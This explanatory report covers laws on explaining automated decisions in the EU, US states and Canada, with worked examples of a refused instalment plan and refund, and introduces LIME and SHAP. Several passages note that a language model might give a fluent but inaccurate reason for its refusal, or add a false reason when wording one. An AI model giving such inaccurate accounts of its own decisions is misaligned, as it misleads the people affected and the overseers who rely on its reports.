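| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The controller | The lender | The deployer |
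| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| If a human makes the final decision | Usually no right, unless the human draws strongly on a score | The right applies | The right applies |

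Article 86 excludes the AI systems for critical infrastructure listed in Annex III. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so a borrower will seldom need it. It matters more to a job applicant whom a manager rejects after reading an AI system's ranking of the candidates, because a human made that decision and no credit was involved.

### When Article 86 applies

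In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The postponed rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows no amendment to it. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which provisions without their own starting date still apply from 2 August 2026. Formally, then, Article 86 has applied since that date, as has Article 50, which covers notices that people are dealing with an AI system.

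Article 86 may cover very few decisions so far. It concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed. A customer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and does not need the classification rule.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every scoring or recruitment system now in use was on the market before December 2027, so Article 111, read literally, exempts the companies that use these systems from Article 86 even after 2027, unless the systems are significantly redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. COBALT notes that the regulation does not clarify which changes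 are substantial enough to end the exemption.

The exemption in Article 111 covers the whole Act and makes no exception for Article 86, but a court might read it more narrowly. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's regulation, the exemption is meant to give providers enough time and spare them new certification. These reasons have little to do with a rejected applicant who wants an explanation.

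### Proposals to strengthen or weaken the right

BEUC, an umbrella group of more than 40 national consumer organisations, asked the EU in January 2026 for guidelines on Article 86. It wants them to:

- clarify how the AI Act fits with the GDPR and other EU laws
- require explanations that help people recognise violations and complain about them
- encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
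- set out two steps, first a request for an explanation and then a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act

BEUC also wants companies that think they owe no explanation to be required to give reasons for refusing within a short, fixed time. It bases these demands largely on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. It argues that Article 86, like the provision at issue in that case, uses the word "meaningful" and should likewise give people what they need to exercise their other rights.

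Some of the demands go well beyond the text of Article 86. BEUC wants explanations to help people find out whether a company used biased data or failed to supervise its system properly. Article 86 requires only an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a company could give without mentioning how the system was tested. Guidelines cannot add duties to a law, and BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if the guidelines prove insufficient.

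A separate European Commission proposal would have weakened the GDPR by rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two sides agree on a new text.

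The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and allows most solely automated decisions, with stricter limits where a company uses sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about significant decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but need not follow it.

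### The refused instalment plan

The customer who wanted to pay for the €480 router in instalments has a strong claim to an explanation under EU law. Software alone refused the plan, and recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the plan was for a year, the customer would also have paid €40 a month, which is more than the monthly payment in CK's case.

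The internet company can easily explain its own part, which is comparing the customer's score of 540 with the minimum of 600. The credit agency has to explain the score, because the company's decision depends entirely on it. A sufficient answer from the agency, with invented details, might be: "We used your payment history and your existing debts. Two unpaid phone bills lowered your score by 70 points. Without them, it would have been 610." From this, the customer learns which data counted and what would have changed the result, and she can object if she paid the bills.

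Under the Consumer Credit Directive, she can put all her questions to the internet company, since it is the lender, but the company may know only the number 540. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU solved this problem by making the agency answer. The directive instead puts the duty on the lender, so the internet company will need a contract with the agency that entitles it to the details behind the number.

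An honest explanation could also show that the lender's rule is unlawful. Article 18 of the directive requires lenders to assess income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as far as necessary and proportionate for the loan, and forbids them to rely only on credit history. If the agency's score reflects only past payments, "you scored 540 and we require 600" describes an assessment that the directive does not allow. The customer could then contest the rule as well as her score.

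### If a language model had made the decision

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet calculated scores from a person's data, and neither judgment concerned a language model. Suppose the internet company stops comparing a score with 600 and instead gives a language model the customer's application, her credit report and a written lending policy, and lets the model approve or refuse the application. The company would then have to work out which procedure and principles the model "actually applied".

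The company could send the customer the lending policy. But the policy contains the principles the company wanted the model to apply, and Liu and colleagues found that models often depart from written policies. The company could instead tell her that the application, the report and the policy went into the model, but this general description would not show which data affected the result.

The company might also ask the model why it refused, but the model's fluent answer might be no more accurate than "equal weighting". Handing over the model's parameters would not help either, because the CJEU has ruled that a bare formula does not count as an explanation.

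The company could do better by following the CJEU's suggestion about varied data and running the same application again with one fact changed. Since the outputs vary, it would have to run each version repeatedly and count the results. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 3 of 20 once the unpaid phone bills are removed. The company could then truthfully tell the customer that the bills were probably decisive. This explanation describes how the system behaves, and it can be faithful even if nobody can find a rule inside the model. However, it covers only the changes someone thought to test, and the company needs the exact input and the same version of the model.

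The same test would also show that the model approved the original application in two runs out of 20. The customer could fairly ask why chance should decide whether she gets credit. Recital 71 calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures that minimise the risk of errors, and a company would struggle to defend a system that gives the same person different answers. It could not use the complexity of language models as an excuse, because the CJEU has rejected that argument.

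The company can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the decision in ordinary code, as in the original case, and using the model only to word the refusal. Even then, the model might add a false reason, such as "because your income is too low", when the software did not use her income. The company can prevent this by having the software insert the true reason as fixed text.

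## Specific reasons for a refusal in United States law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it gave applicants who were refused credit a right to the specific reasons. The right covers refusals by bank employees as well as by software, but it applies only to credit. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will also require companies to explain some other automated decisions.

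After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company in the EU must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, whereas an American creditor must name the principal reasons for a refusal but need not describe how it reached them. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the ECOA, a creditor may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The applicant learns which fact counted against her, but perhaps not how much it counted or how long a residence would have been enough.

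### What a credit notice must contain

Suppose the internet company also sells in Colorado, where the router costs $480. The instalment plan is credit under the ECOA because the customer gets the router now and pays later. The company has 30 days from receiving her completed application to tell her its decision. A notice of refusal must be in writing and contain:

- the decision, with the company's name and address
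- a statement that federal law forbids discrimination in lending, with the name and address of the agency that supervises the company
- the specific reasons, or an offer to provide them if she asks within 60 days

Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Creditors may choose their own method of ranking the reasons. The reasons must describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. American law therefore also requires faithful reasons, though much shorter ones.

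Under Regulation B, a creditor may not explain a refusal only by citing its internal standards or policies, or by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on its scoring system. "You scored 540 and we require 600" describes exactly what the internet company's software did, but it does not tell the customer what was wrong with her application. The rule applies even if an outside agency calculated the score. According to the commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of unpaid debts in a credit report must mention the debts, not just the report.

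Other stock reasons do not satisfy the law when they are inaccurate. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, such as insufficient income for the amount requested. A creditor may use the checklist, but it must not tick the closest reason if its real reason is not listed.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies because the score came from an agency. The company must tell the customer her score, the key factors that lowered it and the agency's name. It must also tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give her the reasons for it. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the CJEU made the agency responsible for explaining the score.

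### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. *Circular 2022-03* stated that a creditor may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so a creditor would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible with some models.

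In *Circular 2023-03*, which dealt with the checklist, the CFPB wrote that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason if a lender refused an applicant because its model counted her profession against her. It also wrote that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped, and that the lender should give details of the purchases that counted against him.

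The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its published view of how the law applies to complex models, including its warning about approximations. The circulars had only interpreted existing duties, so the ECOA still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate ones. The changes to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 concern other matters, such as whether lenders are liable for policies that unintentionally harm one group more than another. Refused applicants can also sue under the ECOA themselves, whatever the CFPB's priorities.

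### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that never took effect. It would have required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in which a high-risk AI system played a substantial part. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace it. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though the firm noted at the time that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

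Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Like Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The law does not cover the refund request, which does not concern any of the listed fields. The credit score would bring the instalment plan under the law. A language model that only words the refusal would not do so by itself, because communicating a decision does not count as making one.

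The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His department published a first draft in August 2026 and, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, asked the public to choose between two tests for when the law applies. A revised draft followed on 6 October. Under this draft, the department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation, since a manager might reach the same conclusion independently.

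But the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove what the manager was thinking. Her assurance that she ignored the score would be weak evidence, because Norton and colleagues found that people sincerely give false reasons for biased choices.

### What a refused person gets in Colorado

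Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the automated system's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person so.

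The law itself no longer mentions principal reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, brought them back. It required companies to:

- state the principal reasons specifically, without relying on "internal standards or policies"
- disclose any score behind the decision and the personal data behind the score
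- disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580

Also under the draft, a deployer does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. This is close to the position the CFPB had withdrawn a year earlier, but it extends beyond credit to jobs and housing. Businesses could object that the department was adding a duty the legislature had dropped. But the law requires the attorney general to clarify the content of these notices and make sure they are meaningful.

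The August draft would let a lender send one notice instead of two. A federal credit notice would be enough if it also included the information Colorado requires about the system and the customer's rights, and if it reached the customer within 30 days of the decision.

The customer can ask how to obtain the data behind the decision and correct factual errors. She could correct a record that wrongly listed a phone bill as unpaid, but not the score of 540, because the law exempts scores, predictions and opinions from correction. The August draft would partly make up for this by requiring the company to repeat the decision with the corrected data. According to Crenshaw, the October draft would let her see the score, which the Chamber opposes because people could use scores to work out how a model operates.

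Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation. His department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups still want more time, while the privacy organisation EPIC and other consumer groups want stronger rules.

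### Meaningful human review

A refused person in Colorado can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training to conduct the review and the authority to change the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the system's limits and the principal factors behind its output.

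Crenshaw calls the draft rules on review too prescriptive and argues that the law requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That summary leaves out the parts of the definition about evidence and not defaulting to the system.

In one respect, the August draft was more lenient than the law appears to be. In its example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and is refused. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking only that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the minimum. For the instalment plan, an employee could do the same by checking that 540 is less than 600. This seems no different from defaulting to the system's output. But if the customer sent proof that she had paid her phone bills, the draft would probably require the reviewer to consider it.

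### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, apply from the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states. California's rules cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would therefore still apply if an employee approved every score without looking further. If a manager studied a job applicant's ranking and application before rejecting him, California's rules would not apply, although Colorado's law still could.

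California requires more information in advance than Colorado, which accepts a prominent public notice that the company uses such a system. Before using the system, a California business must describe the kinds of data that affect the output, how it uses the output and any human's role. After the decision, people can ask how the system processed their data, what its output was and how the business used that output. This explanation is closer to the account of the procedure that European law requires than to a short list of reasons. With some exceptions, the business must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

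Many borrowers will not benefit from California's privacy law. It covers only businesses that exceed certain sizes or use data in certain ways, and it exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already regulates.

### A notice for the refused instalment plan

Here is the main part of a notice that the internet company could send to its Colorado customer:

> We have refused your request to pay for a $480 router in twelve monthly instalments. Our software made this decision automatically, using a credit score of 540 from a credit agency. The only principal reason is that your credit report shows two unpaid phone bills. You can ask for the data we used, correct any mistakes in it and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

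The company would add the score's date and range, the agency's details, the federal statement about discrimination and a link to more information about the system. If a language model had made the decision, the second sentence would have to change. The company could check the sentences as follows:

| Claim in the notice | If a scoring formula decided | If a language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| We refused the plan | Yes, from its records | Yes, from its records |
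| What made the decision, and from what information | Yes, from its records | Yes, if it kept the input and the model's version |
| The unpaid bills were the principal reason | Yes, because the score without them is 610, which is enough | Only as a probability, by repeating the decision with and without the bills |
| There was no other principal reason | Yes, by comparing the points lost for each item | No, because it cannot test every other fact and combination of facts |
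| A member of staff can review the decision | Yes | Yes, but the reviewer may be unable to learn the principal factors |

Even with a formula, the company may need the agency's help to check the reasons.

Repeated runs of a language model can show only that the bills were probably decisive, and Regulation B does not specify how certain a creditor must be of the reason it gives.

The claim that there was no other principal reason matters most for the ECOA's original purpose, which was to prevent discrimination. Suppose the customer's name also affected the model's decision, and the model would usually have approved the same application, unpaid bills included, if the name had suggested a different ethnic group. The sentence about the bills would still pass the company's test, but the notice would conceal the discrimination.

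## What a customer is owed when a chatbot's answer is not a decision

Most replies from customer-service chatbots give information, such as how to restart a router or what a contract costs, rather than make a decision. European and American laws that entitle people to reasons apply to decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters, so they seldom cover such replies, even wrong ones. Customers do have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, and they may be able to claim compensation if a false answer costs them money.

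### Whether the refused refund is a decision

The refused €60 refund is a borderline case. The GDPR lets the customer demand an explanation of a decision only if it was solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The chatbot looked up her order and refused the refund without an employee's involvement. The CJEU has treated even the calculation of a credit score as a decision, so a court might well treat this refusal as one.

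The effects are harder to establish. The refusal does not change the customer's legal position, because the current policy still entitles her to the money. She would have to show that the refusal affected her in a similarly significant way, and for most people losing €60 is not comparable to losing a loan or a job. CK's phone contract cost only €10 a month, but she was refused the contract because of her credit rating. A customer with very little money might still persuade a court that €60 was significant.

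The refusal is also a statement of policy. If the customer had only asked how long the refund period was and the chatbot had answered "14 days", that would hardly be a decision about her, but she could still lose the same €60 if she then didn't apply.

Whether or not the refusal counts as a decision, it is a mistake, and the customer can claim the €60 under the 30-day policy without asking for reasons, provided she knows about the policy. If the refusal did count as a decision, the company would have to explain on request the procedure it had actually applied, and to do that honestly it would have to mention the old page.

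### The European duty to disclose the machine

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, 2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

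The AI Act's definition of a provider includes any company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The internet company rents its language model but built the rest of the chatbot itself, so it is probably the chatbot's provider and responsible for the notice. If it had bought a finished chatbot and run it under the seller's name, the seller would be responsible. Article 50(1) does not cover a company that supplies only the language model, though the Commission encourages such companies to help.

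Customers must learn that they are dealing with a machine by the start of the first interaction. A greeting or a banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough. The Commission considers the following insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a vague name such as "assistant"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

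One prominent notice that the chatbot is an AI system is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI system if a customer asks or seems confused.

A company need not give notice when an employee uses AI to draft a reply, properly reviews it and sends it herself. An employee could therefore check a draft against the same outdated page and send the same wrong refusal, and the customer would not learn that AI had played a part. Merely having staff who could step in does not exempt a company from giving notice.

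The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard based on the average consumer in EU consumer law. The Commission reads the exception narrowly. People must have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, and knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not if customers may think a human wrote its replies. A company also cannot rely on the exception if its chatbot is open to a public that includes children, elderly people or others who may find the use of AI less obvious. The internet company should therefore give the notice even if most of its customers would guess that they are talking to a chatbot.

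Article 50(1) does not require anyone to explain an answer. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI system and then wrongly refuses a refund still complies. The Commission says the notice should help people judge how far to trust a system and avoid relying on it too much. The notice may not achieve this, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment knew that Theta was a chatbot and still usually agreed with its wrong answers to difficult questions. However, the experiment did not test whether they would have agreed even more often with a human.

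The guidelines leave other duties in place, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's ban on misleading consumers and data protection law's duties to inform people.

### Chatbot laws in the American states

Several American states also require companies to disclose chatbots. Newer state laws go further, but mainly for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The laws make three main demands:

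| Demand | Examples | Does it reach customer-service chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is not dealing with a human | Maine, New Jersey, Utah, California | Yes, under different conditions |
| Have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm | New York, California, and from 2027 Oregon and Washington | Often not |
| Report to the state every year | Oregon from 2027, California from July 2027, Colorado | Often not |

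DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the disclosure laws for ordinary commerce. In Maine, a company must disclose a chatbot that may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone was misled. New Jersey's law covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate. California's law on commercial bots applies only if a company intends to deceive people about the bot's identity to encourage a transaction, which is hard to prove. In Utah, a company usually has to disclose the chatbot only if the customer asks. Federal law against deceptive practices can also require disclosure when customers would not expect a chatbot and its use would affect their choices.

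The law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes the stricter rules for companion chatbots. New York requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. California requires companies to publish their protocols and to report on them annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Colorado passed its Chatbot Safety Act in May 2026. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services, and the department must publish data from the reports.

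Many of the companion chatbot laws exempt chatbots that companies use only for business purposes such as customer service. Wiley advises companies to check each definition anyway, because a mistake could be expensive. Oregon's law lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

None of the laws these three firms describe requires a company to explain why its chatbot gave a particular answer. The annual reports cover safety measures and totals for all users, which would not help a customer who was told the wrong refund period.

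### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) shows how a customer can win compensation for a chatbot's false answer without an explanation of why the chatbot gave it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the decision, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

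The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline did not pay. In February 2023, Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

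Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, and that its contract terms ruled out the claim.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed this duty to its customer because it was selling a service.

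The tribunal member wrote that Air Canada had in effect suggested the chatbot "is a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. Its contract argument failed because it had not given the tribunal the relevant terms.

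On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Moffatt said an employee had quoted about $380 per flight by telephone, and Rivers accepted that figure because the airline offered no evidence of a different one. (He also added up the two ticket prices incorrectly, which made the damages $10 too low.)

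Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers did not know whether the reply came from a language model or a script, or whether an outdated document had caused the error. He did not need to know, because the screenshot, the contradictory page and the ticket prices were enough to decide the claim.

The decision is weak authority for other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) regards it as a small step from earlier rulings on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

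The reasoning on negligence is the least developed part of the decision. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not discuss what care it had taken. Another company might show that it tested its chatbot thoroughly, removed old documents promptly and still could not prevent one false answer. A court would then have to consider how the chatbot worked, and an explanation of this could decide the case.

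In the EU, too, companies remain responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling.

### Warnings about financial information

People who take financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT may have less protection than an airline's customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate these chatbots, and its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* warns that people who follow the chatbots' tips are "not covered if things go wrong".

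On 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to help consumers understand the limits of financial information and advice from their models. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes her speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), and reports that 40% of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* describes FCA research in which 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice lost them money.

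A disclaimer could correct both beliefs but would do less to protect people from false answers. In the same research, 73% already knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood it was important to check its sources. But people do not always act on such knowledge. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a link.

Rusu's call is also only a request. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA may still regulate more activities under existing law. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the regulator will review which activities it regulates.

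The FCA has more power over the banks and insurers it already regulates. In November it issued a statement on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers as well as answering their questions, and warned firms to communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*).

### Reaching a human

A European Commission review of consumer law found that EU consumers have no general right to demand human contact when a company's chatbot answers them, Inside Privacy reports. The Commission planned to propose, in the third quarter of 2026, a Digital Fairness Act that could create such a right.

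Existing law prevents companies from offering only a chatbot. They must provide a postal address, telephone number and email address, and the CJEU has held that consumers must be able to contact them directly, quickly and effectively. Inside Privacy concludes that chatbots cannot replace human contact. But an email address does not guarantee a human reply, because a company can also use a language model to answer email.

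Customers have stronger rights in financial services, where EU law lets them ask for human intervention when they deal with automated systems. The GDPR gives a similar right to people affected by significant automated decisions. The internet company's customer can therefore insist on a human review of the refused instalment plan, but probably not of the refused refund. Yet a review would be more useful for the refund, because an employee who looked up the current policy would find the 30-day period and pay the €60. Reviewing the instalment plan might only confirm that 540 is less than 600.

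### Errors that customers cannot detect

Notice and liability are arguably enough for ordinary chatbot replies. Moffatt wanted money and got it without an explanation. A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to correct them, whatever their technical cause. Explaining every reply would be expensive and might do harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made participants more likely to agree with wrong answers.

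But liability helps only if someone makes a claim. Moffatt's chatbot made an error that was easy to notice, because it promised him a refund that the airline then did not pay. The internet company's chatbot understates what customers can claim. A customer reads that the refund period is 14 days, counts 20 and gives up without discovering the error. The notice that she is dealing with AI may make her more cautious, but it does not identify this answer as wrong. Even customers who doubt an answer may not challenge it. The British consumer group Which? told the FCA that many consumers may be uncomfortable challenging an AI agent's recommendation.

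Liability also puts much more pressure on companies to correct answers that are too generous than answers that are too strict. Suppose a company's chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 customers a €60 refund and 20 of them complain. The company pays €1,200 and keeps the €58,800 it owes the others. If the chatbot had wrongly promised 1,000 refunds instead, most of those customers would have asked for their money, and the company would have noticed within days.

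A right to an explanation on request would do little for the other 980 customers, because they have no reason to ask. They depend on someone else comparing the chatbot's answers with the current policy. A consumer group or regulator could do this by asking the chatbot about refunds and checking its replies against the published terms. If the company has kept its conversation logs, it can also find every customer the chatbot refused under the 14-day rule since last spring and pay them without waiting for complaints.

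## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

When a company finds a wrong refusal in its chatbot's logs, its engineers need to know which part of the input led to it. Attribution methods give each part an attribution score, a number representing how much it contributed to the output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the model's parameters. Researchers designed them for models that return a number or a category, such as credit-scoring models, and they are harder to apply to chatbots.

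### Eight versions of the refund request

Suppose the internet company's engineers want to score three parts of the input behind the refused €60 refund: the instruction to make no exceptions (S), the old policy page (P) and the customer's remark that she cancelled after 20 days (M). They leave everything else unchanged, including her question. Each part can be present or absent, which makes eight versions. The engineers run each version many times and count the refusals, with these invented results:

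| Parts present | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| S | 0.20 |
| P | 0.50 |
| M | 0.10 |
| S and P | 0.70 |
| S and M | 0.20 |
| P and M | 0.80 |
| S, P and M | 0.90 |

The remark makes no difference by itself. When the old page is also in the input, the remark raises the chance of refusal from 0.50 to 0.80, because 20 days is too late only under a 14-day limit. The remark's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the input, and each method combines these effects into one number differently.

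The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time from the full input. Without the page, the chance of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.20, so the page scores 0.70. The remark scores 0.20 and the instruction 0.10. These scores add up to 1.00, but the three parts together raised the chance of refusal by only 0.80. Removing either the page or the remark ends their joint effect, so both scores include it.

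### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words.
2. Remove parts at random to make many versions, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a formula in which each part adds a fixed amount to the output if it is present.

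The fixed amounts are the scores. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the model, L is the formula's error, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words that may receive a score. If the engineers weight all eight versions of the refund request equally, they get:

chance of refusal ≈ 0.025 + 0.125 S + 0.575 P + 0.125 M

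Each letter is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. For the full input, the formula gives 0.85, but the measured chance is 0.90. A sum of fixed amounts cannot represent how the page and the remark interact.

Even a rough formula can reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that classified newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were atheist. The model had learned a coincidence in its training data, and the accuracy figure did not show this.

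### Shapley values

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each part changes the output when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

φᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

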